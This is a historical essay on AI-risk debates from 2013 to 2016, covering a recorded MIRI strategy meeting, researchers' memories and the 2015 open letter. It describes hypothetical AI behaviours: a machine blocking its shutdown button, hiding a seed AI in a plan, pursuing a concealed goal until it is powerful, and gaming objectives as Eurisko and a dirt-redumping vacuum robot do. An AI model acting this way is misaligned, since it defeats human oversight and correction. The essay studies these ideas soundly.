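On the other side, Ord argued that some research has to happen in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra people at the end can't make up for lost years. This is the idea behind the 30 years in the example, but Ord was unsure how much it mattered, since the cases he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. His colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that if AGI comes early, few people will have worked on its safety, so each of them will have made more difference than one more researcher would in a crowded field decades later. Early work therefore hedges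 against AGI arriving early, and it can be worth much more than the simple discount implies.

Ord concluded that most of the early effort should go into finding out which problems matter, training people and persuading others to join, with specific technical research coming later. He allowed that some technical work might have to come first, to find out whether the risk was credible and to make the subject respectable enough for other academics to take up. Ord's conclusion fits Marcus's position better than a simple call to start work on safety would, because Marcus had asked in *Unknown Unknowns* for more money to establish "exactly what the risks are". People could begin that work in 2013 without knowing what an AGI would look like.

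## What was said in laboratories and private meetings

Lee Gomes told LeCun that researchers were much harsher about the singularity in private than in public. This is hard to check because few records of private conversations from 2013 survive. Some people recorded theirs and published a transcript within months, while others described them from memory years later, when they knew how deep learning had turned out.

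The recordings are better evidence, because they include mistakes the speakers might later have preferred to forget. The fullest is of a meeting on 27 October 2013, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, and Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, discussed the institute's strategy with three critics. The critics were Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. All five belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers.

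According to MIRI, they recorded much of the conversation, then edited and paraphrased it, partly for privacy, into a 62-page transcript. Steinhardt also drafted a summary of the disagreements. Yudkowsky thought it put his side badly and wrote his own versions, and the group dropped a couple of points because they could not agree on the wording. The transcript is therefore a better guide to who argued what than to anyone's exact words. It is a poor guide to views in the average AI laboratory, because Steinhardt was the only one of the five training as an AI researcher and all of them already thought the subject was worth discussing for most of a day.

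### Whether safety has to come first

Yudkowsky wanted to build what he called Friendly AI, a superintelligent machine that reliably keeps to human values. In the transcript from Open Philanthropy (2014), he says he never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its machine safe. Its builders would need to have been far more concerned from the start than those of any project he saw. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, which engineers design differently from ordinary programs because they need guarantees about its behaviour. He thought the quickest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow programs, which nobody designing for safety from the start would build.

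Steinhardt saw a trade-off between technical research on safety and persuasion. He argued that the more research people do, the later in a machine's development its builders can add safety. Building it in from the start takes the least research but the most persuasion, because the builders have to care about safety before they begin.

Amodei asked which parts of a machine the rule applied to. Vision systems already classified images through internal processes that nobody could follow, and their makers had not designed them with safety in mind. He doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained one. It might act on a false picture of the world, but a capable machine could probably learn the limits of its own vision. He imagined eighty modules stacked like Lego bricks and asked how far up the stack people had to start thinking about the machine's goals.

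He then gave an example. Suppose that within 10 or 20 years someone, probably Google, built a system that could see about as well as the human visual cortex, and sold it for use in planes and robots. If the system worked statistically, like a neural network, would Yudkowsky put it in a Friendly AI?

Yudkowsky said he would be "basically happy" to do so, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the module only formed beliefs and made no decisions. He would be much more nervous about a soup of mutating programs that sometimes escaped from their container. Amodei replied that Google was unlikely to build such a thing, if only because it would be bad design, and Yudkowsky agreed that very few modern algorithms were like that. But he said he would worry far more about present-day algorithms if they ran on a computer the size of the moon.

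The two men therefore hardly disagreed about the opaque module. Yudkowsky cared about whether a part forms beliefs or chooses actions, above all actions that change the machine itself. He gave the example of a program that searches for mathematical proofs. If people can check its proofs, its makers can build it however they like, provided it can't break out and damage the rest of the system. But a mistake in the part that rewrites the machine's own code could permanently change the machine's goals. Builders who start from a safe design can tell which parts need less care. Yudkowsky thought that people might salvage pieces from a finished conglomerate of programs, but that they probably could not make the whole conform to a safe design.

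### What a thousand successful tests can show

Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees at all. Yudkowsky said he trusted them to guarantee exactly what they covered. If 1,000 independent draws from the same barrel had all gone well, he would accept that the next had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. This agrees with a standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession. If n independent trials have produced f failures, and every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next trial fails is

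(f + 1) / (n + 2) = 1 / 1,002

for f = 0 and n = 1,000. The rule works only if the next draw comes from the same barrel. A machine that has become far more intelligent can do things it could not do while people were testing it, so Yudkowsky thought the earlier successes gave little assurance about what it would do next.

To illustrate this, he described an AI that had made people happy every time anyone checked. Its real goal was to produce smiles, and at first it could do so only by making people happy. Once it was powerful enough to make smiles directly, it covered everything with smiley faces. Amodei and Steinhardt found this implausible because the machine would first need a detailed model of what makes people happy, and a machine with such a model seemed unlikely to them to have such a crude goal. Steinhardt added that the world changes all the time, so a system that couldn't cope with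 change would fail long before it became superintelligent.

Yudkowsky replied that the machine understood the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, and that its programmers had misunderstood the machine. He thought wrong values were harder to detect than wrong beliefs, because "reality bites back" only against beliefs. A machine that thinks objects fall upwards will soon either correct itself or be destroyed. A machine with the wrong goal gets no such warning, since it may be achieving that goal very well. Amodei suggested that many potentially world-ending machines would first make some crippling mistake about the world, so competent machines might also tend to be safe. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe machine has to work, but said that a working machine could still be dangerous.

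The example answers Steinhardt's point about change, because the imagined machine handles change very well. It is less convincing as evidence that anyone would build a machine with such a goal without noticing. The programmers know only how the machine has behaved. If they could also read its plans, or correct its goals while it was still weak, they would have much more to rely on than a record of successful tests.

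### Whether people could read the machine's plans

Karnofsky expected that people would eventually have to solve the hard problems about values, but thought they should wait until they had more advanced AI to experiment on. He had earlier suggested that an AI might work like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driver to decide. Yudkowsky thought people would follow such recommendations without really understanding them. They might ask for the design of a protein laboratory to cure malaria and receive one that also contained the seed of a small AI, labelled as a way to make the cure more efficient. The machine might have left out the detail as unimportant, or given an explanation that was too hard to follow, without trying to hide anything.

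Amodei answered that people could ask the machine to predict what would happen. If the plan included another AI, the forecast should show a very different future. Yudkowsky said this could still fail if somebody had limited forecasts to one year, thinking that would make the machine safer.

Amodei also proposed keeping as little as possible in the machine's memory between steps, to give it less scope for manipulating people. Yudkowsky objected that if a machine can design a wing, lose its memory and then design an aeroplane to fit the wing, it can also work out the same manipulation again. He compared such proposals to a game of whack-a-mole, because a powerful machine would have many reasons to resist or get around human control and each safeguard would deal with only one of them.

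But Yudkowsky also said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency, meaning the ability to see how a machine reaches its decisions, was easier than he thought. Amodei called this "the linchpin point". Yudkowsky was pessimistic because he thought researchers in the field had historically found methods that worked and tried to understand them only afterwards. Steinhardt thought the two happened together, since researchers need some understanding of a program to debug it.

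### How little of the argument depended on deep learning

A year after the ImageNet contest, Yudkowsky and Steinhardt were discussing transparency. Yudkowsky recalled the old enthusiasm for neural networks that nobody understood and asked, "they lost, right?" Steinhardt told him that neural networks were "the hottest thing around".

Yudkowsky knew about some of the newer networks and thought they were easier to understand than the old ones because researchers could see what categories the units in the middle were forming. He said people were now happy to have methods with theoretical justifications and transparent internals, and Steinhardt agreed. Both were too hopeful, since the networks that later dominated the field became far larger and harder to interpret.

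The most worried person in the room based his argument on the possibility of an intelligence explosion and on Omohundro's claim about self-protection and resources. Neither idea depends on neural networks, so he was not reacting to the success of deep learning. In another Open Philanthropy transcript (2014), of a conversation on 16 January, Yudkowsky said that self-improving AI could "come out of left field relative to what's going on today".

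His "30 years" seems to have been a round number for a long time ahead. It was not a forecast based on recent progress either. He used the number three times in the October meeting: for the distant AGI project, for how long people would go on neglecting the problem of specifying a machine's goals, and for an imagined event that would finally make everyone take AI seriously. Thirty years still seemed short to him because he thought safety would take so much work. He estimated, for example, that a machine that only answered questions and had no goals of its own would take another 50 years to develop after Friendly AI.

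In January Yudkowsky described AI as a "mainline" risk with a probability above 50%, though he did not define the event. Karnofsky thought AGI was "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing". Yudkowsky asked whether their whole disagreement came from how they imagined AI would develop, and Karnofsky said that was possible.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both rejected the argument that people should support MIRI "if there's even a chance" that it would help, because so many future lives were at stake. Karnofsky complained that people told him this when he criticised MIRI, and Yudkowsky said he had asked people to stop using such arguments. Yudkowsky's own case depended on the danger being likely. Karnofsky thought it was unlikely, but he still said there was "not nearly enough funding" for work on existential risks. He wanted to compare them with other neglected problems before deciding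 how much to recommend.

### A shutdown button that a machine has no reason to block

Legg had doubted that much safety work was possible before anyone knew how a human-level machine would work. Towards the end of the October meeting, Yudkowsky suggested a problem he thought people could already study, which was how to design a machine that has a shutdown button and no reason to stop anyone from pressing it.

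Steinhardt first suggested that any program could check one input regularly and stop soon after it changed from zero to one. Yudkowsky objected that this was a fact about the computer and did not change the machine's goals.

A machine designed to build the tallest possible stack of red blocks might expect to stack 100 blocks if it runs all day, but only 40 if somebody presses its shutdown button at noon. The rule forces it to stop once the button is pressed, but it can gain 60 blocks by covering the button with its hand first. Rewarding the machine for being shut down creates a new problem, because if the reward is large enough, the machine will try to press the button itself.

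Steinhardt agreed that a machine built to his rule would block the button. But he thought the full problem depended on several other unsolved problems, such as how a machine should reason about itself as part of the world, and he would have worked on those first. He and Yudkowsky had shown that it was possible to make some progress on a safety problem without knowing what an AGI would look like, though they found it hard to agree on which problem to study.

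### Steinhardt's advice on persuading researchers

Steinhardt talked to Muehlhauser again on 21 January 2014, and MIRI (2014) published a summary of the conversation. He thought MIRI might differ from other researchers mainly in its culture and way of communicating. He would start with the harm that badly engineered systems can do, point out that people were relying on more and more autonomous systems, and conclude that researchers had to learn to avoid "unacceptable software errors". This argument doesn't depend on belief in self-improving machines. Steinhardt disagreed with MIRI's "orthogonality thesis", the claim that a machine with any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, but he still thought safety was "really important".

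His approach also connected safety to a problem computer scientists already recognised. Specialists in program analysis were fairly good at proving that a program met a formal requirement, but found it much harder to write a requirement that captured what people wanted. Steinhardt said few people worked on this because they saw no good way to start, and that specialists would be very happy to see progress.

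Muehlhauser liked the idea and had once drafted something similar, but he said some people feared it would attract researchers to work of little value. He thought engineers might not be able to test a self-improving AGI, switch it off, adjust it and test it again, as they can with a self-driving car. Steinhardt still preferred to work through increasingly difficult problems, but acknowledged that the easier ones might need a different kind of work.

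They also disagreed about how much timescales mattered. Muehlhauser said researchers would tell him AI was 300 years away and then admit they had never really thought about it. He would ask them to think in hours of research instead of calendar years. If AI needs 300 years of work at 2014 staffing levels, but the number of researchers doubles every ten years and each new one contributes as much as the earlier ones, the work will take about 45 years. He found that people had not considered even this simple point.

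Steinhardt argued that even the best long-range forecasters had a terrible record, and that a researcher could work on the next fundamental problem whether AI was 20, 50 or 100 years away. He said it might be different if AI was only 10 years away, but he thought that very unlikely. Muehlhauser replied that someone who expected AI in more than 150 years should perhaps work on biological risks instead. Steinhardt accepted that a timescale might affect which field a person chose, but not which problems they worked on within it.

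Muehlhauser was more puzzled by the many AI scientists who thought AGI was feasible within 50 years and would transform the world, yet wrote as if making it safe would be fairly easy. He talked to researchers regularly but couldn't tell whether they believed this or wrote it to protect their funding and status. Steinhardt suggested that they might be too optimistic about their plans, might not want to think that their work could do harm, or might simply trust themselves not to do anything stupid. These explanations were guesses by two people who wanted more safety research.

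### What a student remembers of the Montreal laboratory

David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, was a student there when deep learning took off. He recalls a short talk about neural networks in 2009 that ended with the conventional view that they didn't work. At the time, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. In late 2012, while deciding what to study, he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online course, which covered deep learning's success on ImageNet and a network that generated text one character at a time. The text rambled but contained plausible invented words. Krueger says his estimate fell from a century to a couple of decades in one afternoon.

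Other people saw the same results and hardly changed their minds. Krueger had not yet chosen a field, so he had no rival method to defend and no memory of earlier disappointments. That may have made him quicker to see what was new, or easier to impress.

In 2013 Krueger joined the laboratory of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons for not worrying about human extinction, that they welcomed the prospect of AI replacing people, or that they had not really thought about the question. He says that most had not thought about it, although some did welcome the prospect. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that "nobody was really thinking about it". He also said that for most of his time in the field the subject was taboo, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

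Krueger had little evidence for so broad a claim about 2013. By his own account, he kept quiet at first. The only early conversation he describes took place over drinks, when a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would eat the Earth, and the others looked at him as if he were mad. He thinks he had a few more such conversations, but he remembers no details of any from before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The labmate had at least thought of the question, and people who were startled by Krueger's answer may have had milder worries that they did not mention.

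The transcripts support the more modest claim that most researchers had not studied the issue. Muehlhauser said so in January 2014. In the October meeting, Karnofsky and Amodei accepted Yudkowsky's complaint that people he talked to about Friendly AI had little intelligent to say. These remarks date from the time, so hindsight can't explain them. But all these witnesses thought the subject deserved more attention, and they might have mistaken a researcher who had briefly considered the danger and dismissed it for one who had never considered it. There were also exceptions, such as David Plaisted, who had told Kruel that he had long wondered about such questions.

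### The argument with Bengio in 2015

In early 2015 Bengio went on Radio Canada to play down fears of superintelligence. Krueger recalls that Bengio then sent the interview to the laboratory's mailing list, along with an article criticising a recent open letter on AI safety. Krueger replied with a long email, which he has since published.

In the email, Krueger wrote that he agreed more with the alarmists than with their critics, though not entirely. He thought the research agenda accompanying the open letter did not sound urgent enough, probably because it was meant to win wide support. He called for a radical shift of research towards AI risk, but thought political change was even more important, because competition would push companies and countries to use powerful AI whatever the long-term dangers. He pointed out that nobody had solved the problem of the shutdown button. For more opinions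 from researchers, he recommended Kruel's interviews, where he had recognised the names of Legg and Schmidhuber, among others.

The discussion ran to 66 replies, with 21 from Krueger, 11 from Bengio and 34 from others. That is a lot for a taboo subject, but Krueger remembers virtually everyone he talked to about it mocking him or calling him crazy. A student might also argue on an internal mailing list and still avoid the subject in a job interview. Even so, by 2015 the head of the laboratory was openly debating it with his students.

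Krueger may have misremembered the article. His email quotes an admission by its author that matches one in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). That article praised the open letter as even-handed and attacked journalists for making it sound apocalyptic. If this is what Bengio sent, Krueger's later description makes Bengio seem more hostile to the letter than he was. Bengio had signed the letter, as Korbonits noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (May 2015).

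Krueger also recalls Bengio saying that people were worried because they read too much science fiction. This fits what Bengio said publicly a year later in an interview with Knight (2016), *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*. He complained that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress of AI, and said that impressive demonstrations reminded people of science fiction. He also said that machines did improve themselves, but only very slowly and in very specialised ways. Yet he agreed that people should discuss the eventual consequences of AI, and said he was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and job losses. Krueger's story leaves out Bengio's concern about how AI might be misused.

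Krueger most vividly remembers an argument that Bengio made in person at around the same time. Bengio said that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. A sperm whale's brain does weigh nearly 8 kilograms, compared with about 1.4 for a human's. The argument is a reasonable objection to the view, held by many of the forecasters Armstrong and Sotala studied, that machines will become intelligent as soon as they have enough computing power.

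Comparing whale and human brains doesn't show that machines can't become far more intelligent than people. The brains differ in organisation as well as size, so the comparison is little help in predicting what happens when researchers enlarge a network that already works well. It also shows that a better-organised brain can outperform one more than five times as heavy. That would worry someone who expects machines to improve their own designs, since it suggests that better organisation alone could bring large gains.

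Krueger cites Bengio's reply about whales as an example of how poor the arguments against concern were. He does not say what Bengio was replying to, but it may have been a crude claim about computing power. People tend to remember an opponent's worst argument, so this one was probably not typical of the weeks of discussion around it.

Krueger has a stake in how people see this period. He now runs Evitable, through which he wants to "put an end to the reckless race to develop superintelligence", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* A story in which the experts had never thought about the danger supports his view that governments should step in. He has also said he tries to write his daily blog posts in an hour or two, and if he wrote his memories of Montreal that quickly, they probably contain small mistakes. The email is the most reliable part of his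 account, though it is only one side of a long discussion.

### How Legg tested recruits at DeepMind

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told TIME in 2023 that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and the risks it could pose, to "see how they react to it". He said many people found the idea "completely bonkers", and he wanted to know how comfortable applicants were thinking about things far beyond the state of the art. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, said her conversations with Legg made her worry about her children's future.

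Legg gave no dates for these interviews, so they may show little about 2013. He also benefits from the story, which makes him look far-sighted and his company serious about risk. His replies to Kruel in 2011 show that he already held these views, including that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028, but they don't show how applicants reacted. He also recalled that Hinton and Bengio had thought his prediction "pretty crazy", which at least fits Bengio's public remarks in 2016.

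Legg said he first made the prediction more than twenty years earlier, when he was a software engineer and had just read a book by Ray Kurzweil. So the prediction, like Yudkowsky's worries, came long before the success of deep learning. Of the people whose conversations are recorded here, only Krueger says that deep learning sharply shortened his timescale.

Legg's interviews may also have influenced who worked at DeepMind. If he favoured applicants who could discuss AGI comfortably, and those who found it absurd went elsewhere, the staff would have taken the idea more seriously than AI researchers in general. By 2023 about 600 employees, a quarter of the company, had joined an internal group Legg had started for people interested in AGI. Their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what the wider field believed, because he had helped to choose them.

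## How the disagreement became a public dispute, 2014 to 2016

At the end of 2013 people still argued about AI risk mostly in emails, at small conferences and among friends. By the end of 2016 the argument was public, with a best-seller, an open letter with thousands of signatures, and two sides that cited polls against each other. Documents show links between some of these events, while others only followed one another in time.

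### The ethics board Google promised

On 26 January 2014 Amir Efrati of The Information reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google was paying more than $500 million for DeepMind. Two people familiar with the deal told him that Google had also agreed to create an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. Khatchadourian adds that DeepMind's work could never be used for espionage or defence, and that the board would oversee the research as it came closer to its goal.

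According to 9to5Google, a person familiar with the deal later told The Economist's magazine 1843 that Google and DeepMind had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the sale. Under the agreement, Google could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and the ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

If this is right, DeepMind's founders were bargaining over who would control AGI at about the time they were training a network to play Breakout. A contract is better evidence of concern than a later interview, because people may have to give something up to get the terms they want. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian in 2017 that as far as he knew Google's offer had not been the highest, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because of the board. But Tallinn had not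 taken part in the negotiations. The agreement also protected the founders' independence whether or not AGI ever arrived, which gave them a more ordinary reason to want it.

The Atari results came out a few weeks before the sale and may have raised DeepMind's price. The founders were already worried before the results, and Shane Legg had put that worry in writing in 2011.

Outsiders learned almost nothing about the board. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said it had met and its main purpose so far was to educate its own members. A year later the company still would not tell The Guardian who sat on it or what they discussed, although it had published the names of a separate board for its health projects. Bostrom defended the silence, saying that a body concerned with long-term questions should do its work well rather than quickly. That was a reasonable argument,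 but outsiders could not tell whether the board was working carefully or doing nothing.

### Four scientists and a film

Later in 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used *Transcendence*, a film about a superhuman machine, to argue that people should take the prospect of such machines seriously. His co-authors were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written the standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Independent published their article as *Stephen Hawking* (2014).

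In May 2014, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in the Independent that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and that "it might also be the last". They argued that no physical law prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a brain does, and they thought I. J. Good's intelligence explosion was possible. AI's short-term effects would depend on who controlled it, they wrote, and its long-term effects on whether anyone could control it at all. They said the world was responding to AI as if aliens had announced that they would arrive in a few decades and people had replied, "call us when you get here".

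The point about physics shows that such machines are possible, but not when they might come. The article based its case about timing on recent progress, and its examples were self-driving cars, IBM's Watson and the assistants on mobile phones. It did not mention neural networks, so anyone who took it as alarm about deep learning was reading that into it.

### The reception of "Superintelligence"

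Bostrom's *Superintelligence* also came out in 2014 and became a New York Times best-seller. Much of its argument resembled Omohundro's claim about self-protection and resources. One of Bostrom's examples was Eurisko, a real program that learned a naval war game by playing 10,000 matches. In 1981 it won a national tournament with thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them meant as cannon fodder. The organisers changed the rules, and the next year it won again by sinking its own damaged ships. Eurisko did what its designer had asked, and Bostrom wanted readers to imagine the same single-mindedness in a machine that could act outside a game.

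Bostrom also argued for starting early, because he feared that working out how to control a superintelligent machine would take longer than building one, and that there might be little warning. Researchers could spend decades matching the intelligence of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then what he called the village idiot. But the brains of a village idiot and a genius are almost identical, so a machine might get from one to the other with little further work, even if progress had looked slow until then.

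Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX and Bill Gates both recommended Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Musk called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Many AI researchers thought the book's main ideas were implausible. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems, told Raffi Khatchadourian of the *New Yorker* that it was ridiculous to discuss such things when AI was "eons away". Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft, thought the dispute was really about religion. Oren Etzioni called the fear of AI a "Frankenstein complex".

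Etzioni's considered view was milder than his phrase suggested. He agreed that the field would one day have to face Bostrom's questions. He had once written a short paper on them, but then decided they were too remote for useful work. He thought much of the disagreement depended on "what time scale you are thinking about". He accepted that he might be wrong, but asked for evidence.

Russell answered this demand with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the remark in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used the story to show that a missing breakthrough can arrive overnight. It is a good warning against trusting experts who say something will never happen, but people remember it because the reversal was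 so quick. Breakthroughs that took a century, as experts had expected, are rarely retold as stories.

In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said that getting a computer to describe a picture would need another cycle of basic research, which he expected to take at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that produced captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio replied that the system only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He added that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong.

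Tom Mitchell, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the distance to AGI depended on how many separate tricks intelligence needs. AGI was very far off if the brain is a million evolved hacks, such as one for smells and another for faces, but it might not be if there are only a couple of dozen general mechanisms. Computers had learned to see fairly well without a million hacks, and Mitchell no longer saw the "gaping holes" he had seen 25 years earlier. He is one of the few senior researchers on record from these years whose reasons for thinking AGI might be closer clearly included the success of deep learning.

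### The Puerto Rico letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped to found, brought AI researchers together in San Juan with people who worried about their work. No journalists were present, and participants could not repeat anyone's remarks without permission (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). Tegmark told Khatchadourian that somebody had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fist fights.

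The open letter followed within days. The Future of Humanity Institute says Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Oxford, wrote the first draft of the letter and its research agenda, and that both documents reflect many of the priorities discussed at the conference. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), posted by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, dates the letter to 11 January and reports over 70 initial signatories. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AAAI's magazine reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

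*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, recommends only more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Its signatories do not call for a slowdown or new laws. The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, and it uses the
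phrase "potential pitfalls" rather than the word "risk".

Two of the letter's drafters had also worked on the article in The Independent, and both texts contain the same long sentence about how everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. In the article, this is soon followed by a warning that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history. The drafters left that warning out of the letter and went on to the value of research instead. They also described AI research as "progressing steadily", where the article had "progressing rapidly".

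The drafters did not explain these changes. The most likely reason is that they wanted wide support, which Krueger had suspected was a motive behind the agenda. But a text meant to reflect a conference of people who disagreed would probably have been mild anyway.

### What was in the research agenda

The agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), which has the same title as the letter, is more explicit. It begins with short-term problems: the effect of automation on jobs and inequality, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It then sets out four kinds of technical work. The first two are verification ("Did I build the system right?") and validity ("Did I build the right system?"). The other two are security, which is about keeping out intruders, and control, which is about whether people can still fix a system after they have built it wrongly.

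The difference between verification and validity is the most important for the later debate. A proof that a system is safe has the form

if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ,

where φ is a list of assumptions about the world and ψ is a list of requirements. Such a proof can be flawless and still fail to protect anyone. The assumptions φ may be false, or the requirements ψ may leave out something people care about. The agenda borrows an example from Russell's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible. It empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. It would be better to require a clean floor, but no proof can show that a requirement captures everything people want, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable".

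The long-term part of the agenda covers machines that can learn as broadly as people and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. One problem it raises is how to verify a machine that repeatedly rewrites itself. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't use its own methods in the obvious way to show that a similar system is reliable, so a machine can't simply prove that its successor will reason correctly.

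Russell and his co-authors justified this work without predicting when general intelligence would arrive. They wrote that few researchers would confidently call the chance of achieving it in the foreseeable future negligible, and that a non-negligible chance is enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down.

The comparison leaves something out. An insurer pays if the house burns, whereas research may achieve nothing. Let p be the chance of a disaster without the research, r the share of that danger the research would remove, L the loss and C the cost. The research is worth paying for if

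p · r · L > C.

The agenda argued that p is not negligible, but Legg's doubt in 2011 was about r. If L is seven billion lives, p is 1% and r is one in a thousand, the research saves 70,000 lives on average, so almost any guess at r seems enough to justify it. This is very close to the "even a chance" reasoning that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had both rejected. The agenda is more convincing where it lists work that would be useful even if p were zero, such as better methods for verifying ordinary software.

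In December 2014 an AI veteran who signed himself DCL commented on a newspaper article by Marcus. He wrote that in more than fifty years in the field he had seen nothing to be frightened of, "except trusting it to work", which suggested that even researchers who did not fear AI might welcome work on its reliability. Marcus had put the threat to the species many decades away and recommended research on program verification and laws for risky uses of automation. The Puerto Rico agenda included both subjects a month later, but there is no evidence that they came from him, and computer scientists had discussed verification for decades.

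### What a signature meant

The letter's list of prominent signatories includes Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dileep George of Vicarious, the company LeCun had accused of hype. Yudkowsky and Etzioni also signed, as did Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the Asilomar panel. The letter cites that panel as one of its inspirations, even though the panel had been sceptical.

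A researcher could sign the letter and still think that extinction was a fantasy, so signing did not imply agreement with Bostrom. But the letter made it respectable to support safety research. Russell wrote around this time that senior people who had never shown any concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". He was campaigning for the cause, so people who agreed with him were probably more likely to confide in him.

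Galef (2015) announced in *January 2015 Newsletter* that Musk had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme, about a fiftieth of what Google had paid for DeepMind. Researchers applied for grants rather than dismissing the programme, and Bostrom's institute received $1.5 million to set up a policy unit. The newsletter does not record why Musk made the gift. He had praised Bostrom's book months earlier, but that does not show that the book prompted it.

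### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known reply to those alarmed about AI came from Andrew Ng, who had left Google and was now chief scientist at Baidu, a Chinese search company. He said in 2015 that he did not worry about evil AI "for the same reason I don't worry about overpopulation on Mars". This is the wording Khatchadourian quotes, without naming Ng. Ng accepted that Mars might be overcrowded in hundreds of years and that this would then be a serious problem, but he saw no way to work on it productively yet.

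Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is a better argument than it sounds, because anyone studying that problem in 2015 would have had to guess where people would live, how they would get their food and what they would want. Legg took the danger far more seriously than Ng did, but he had expected abstract analysis of AGI to be unreliable for much the same reason.

The comparison with overpopulation on Mars is weaker in two places. Overpopulation builds up slowly, so settlers would have years to respond after the first signs of crowding, but Bostrom's case rests on the possibility that a superintelligent machine would give no such warning. Also, nobody in 2015 was spending large sums to bring about overpopulation on Mars, while DeepMind had more than a hundred researchers with doctorates and a mission that Hassabis described as "solve intelligence". Russell later suggested a different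 comparison, in which people plan to move everybody to Mars without first considering what they will breathe.

When Bostrom spoke at the Royal Society in London in 2015, an audience member objected that people can't even control computer worms, so they should expect to work with advanced AI, or for it, instead of containing it. Bostrom said he was a little frustrated that some people thought the problem was hopeless, others thought it would solve itself, and both groups concluded that nobody had to do anything yet.

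Other critics said that talk of extinction distracted people from harm AI was already doing. Ng wanted governments, universities and companies to discuss the jobs machines would take rather than killer robots. In the New York Times in June 2016, the researcher Kate Crawford wrote that worry about superintelligence distracted from systems already making inequality worse at work and in the courts. She pointed out that the people most worried about machines taking over were mainly rich white men, who had little to fear from a biased algorithm.

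The charge that long-term fears draw attention away from present harms is hard to sustain against the Puerto Rico agenda, which puts jobs, privacy and weapons before any long-term problem and notes that automation may do most damage along lines of "race, class, and gender". The charge fits newspapers better, since an editor who runs an article about killer robots may well drop one about biased software. Khatchadourian observed that the press caricatured both sides, with headlines about either doom or a reprieve from it.

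The critics assumed that attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other, though nobody measured whether it did. Bostrom made the same assumption but feared the opposite result. When Khatchadourian asked him about researchers' growing interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars, he worried that it would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term", but then reflected that building bridges between the groups might be useful. Technical work can serve both purposes, as the vacuum cleaner example shows, but funds for a study of extinction can't also pay for a study of sentencing software.

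### Scott Alexander's list

Each side also claimed that the experts agreed with it. In early 2015 several publications ran articles contrasting worried celebrities with unworried AI researchers. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, noticed that most of these articles quoted the same few researchers, usually Ng and LeCun. That May he published a list of prominent researchers who had expressed concern about AI.

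He included only well-regarded professors and industrial scientists who had made strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk". He found ten living researchers, and added Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The ten included Legg, McAllester, Omohundro, Russell, Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton thought there was a significant chance of human-level AI within the lifetimes of his audience, and told them that such machines "will not be under our control".

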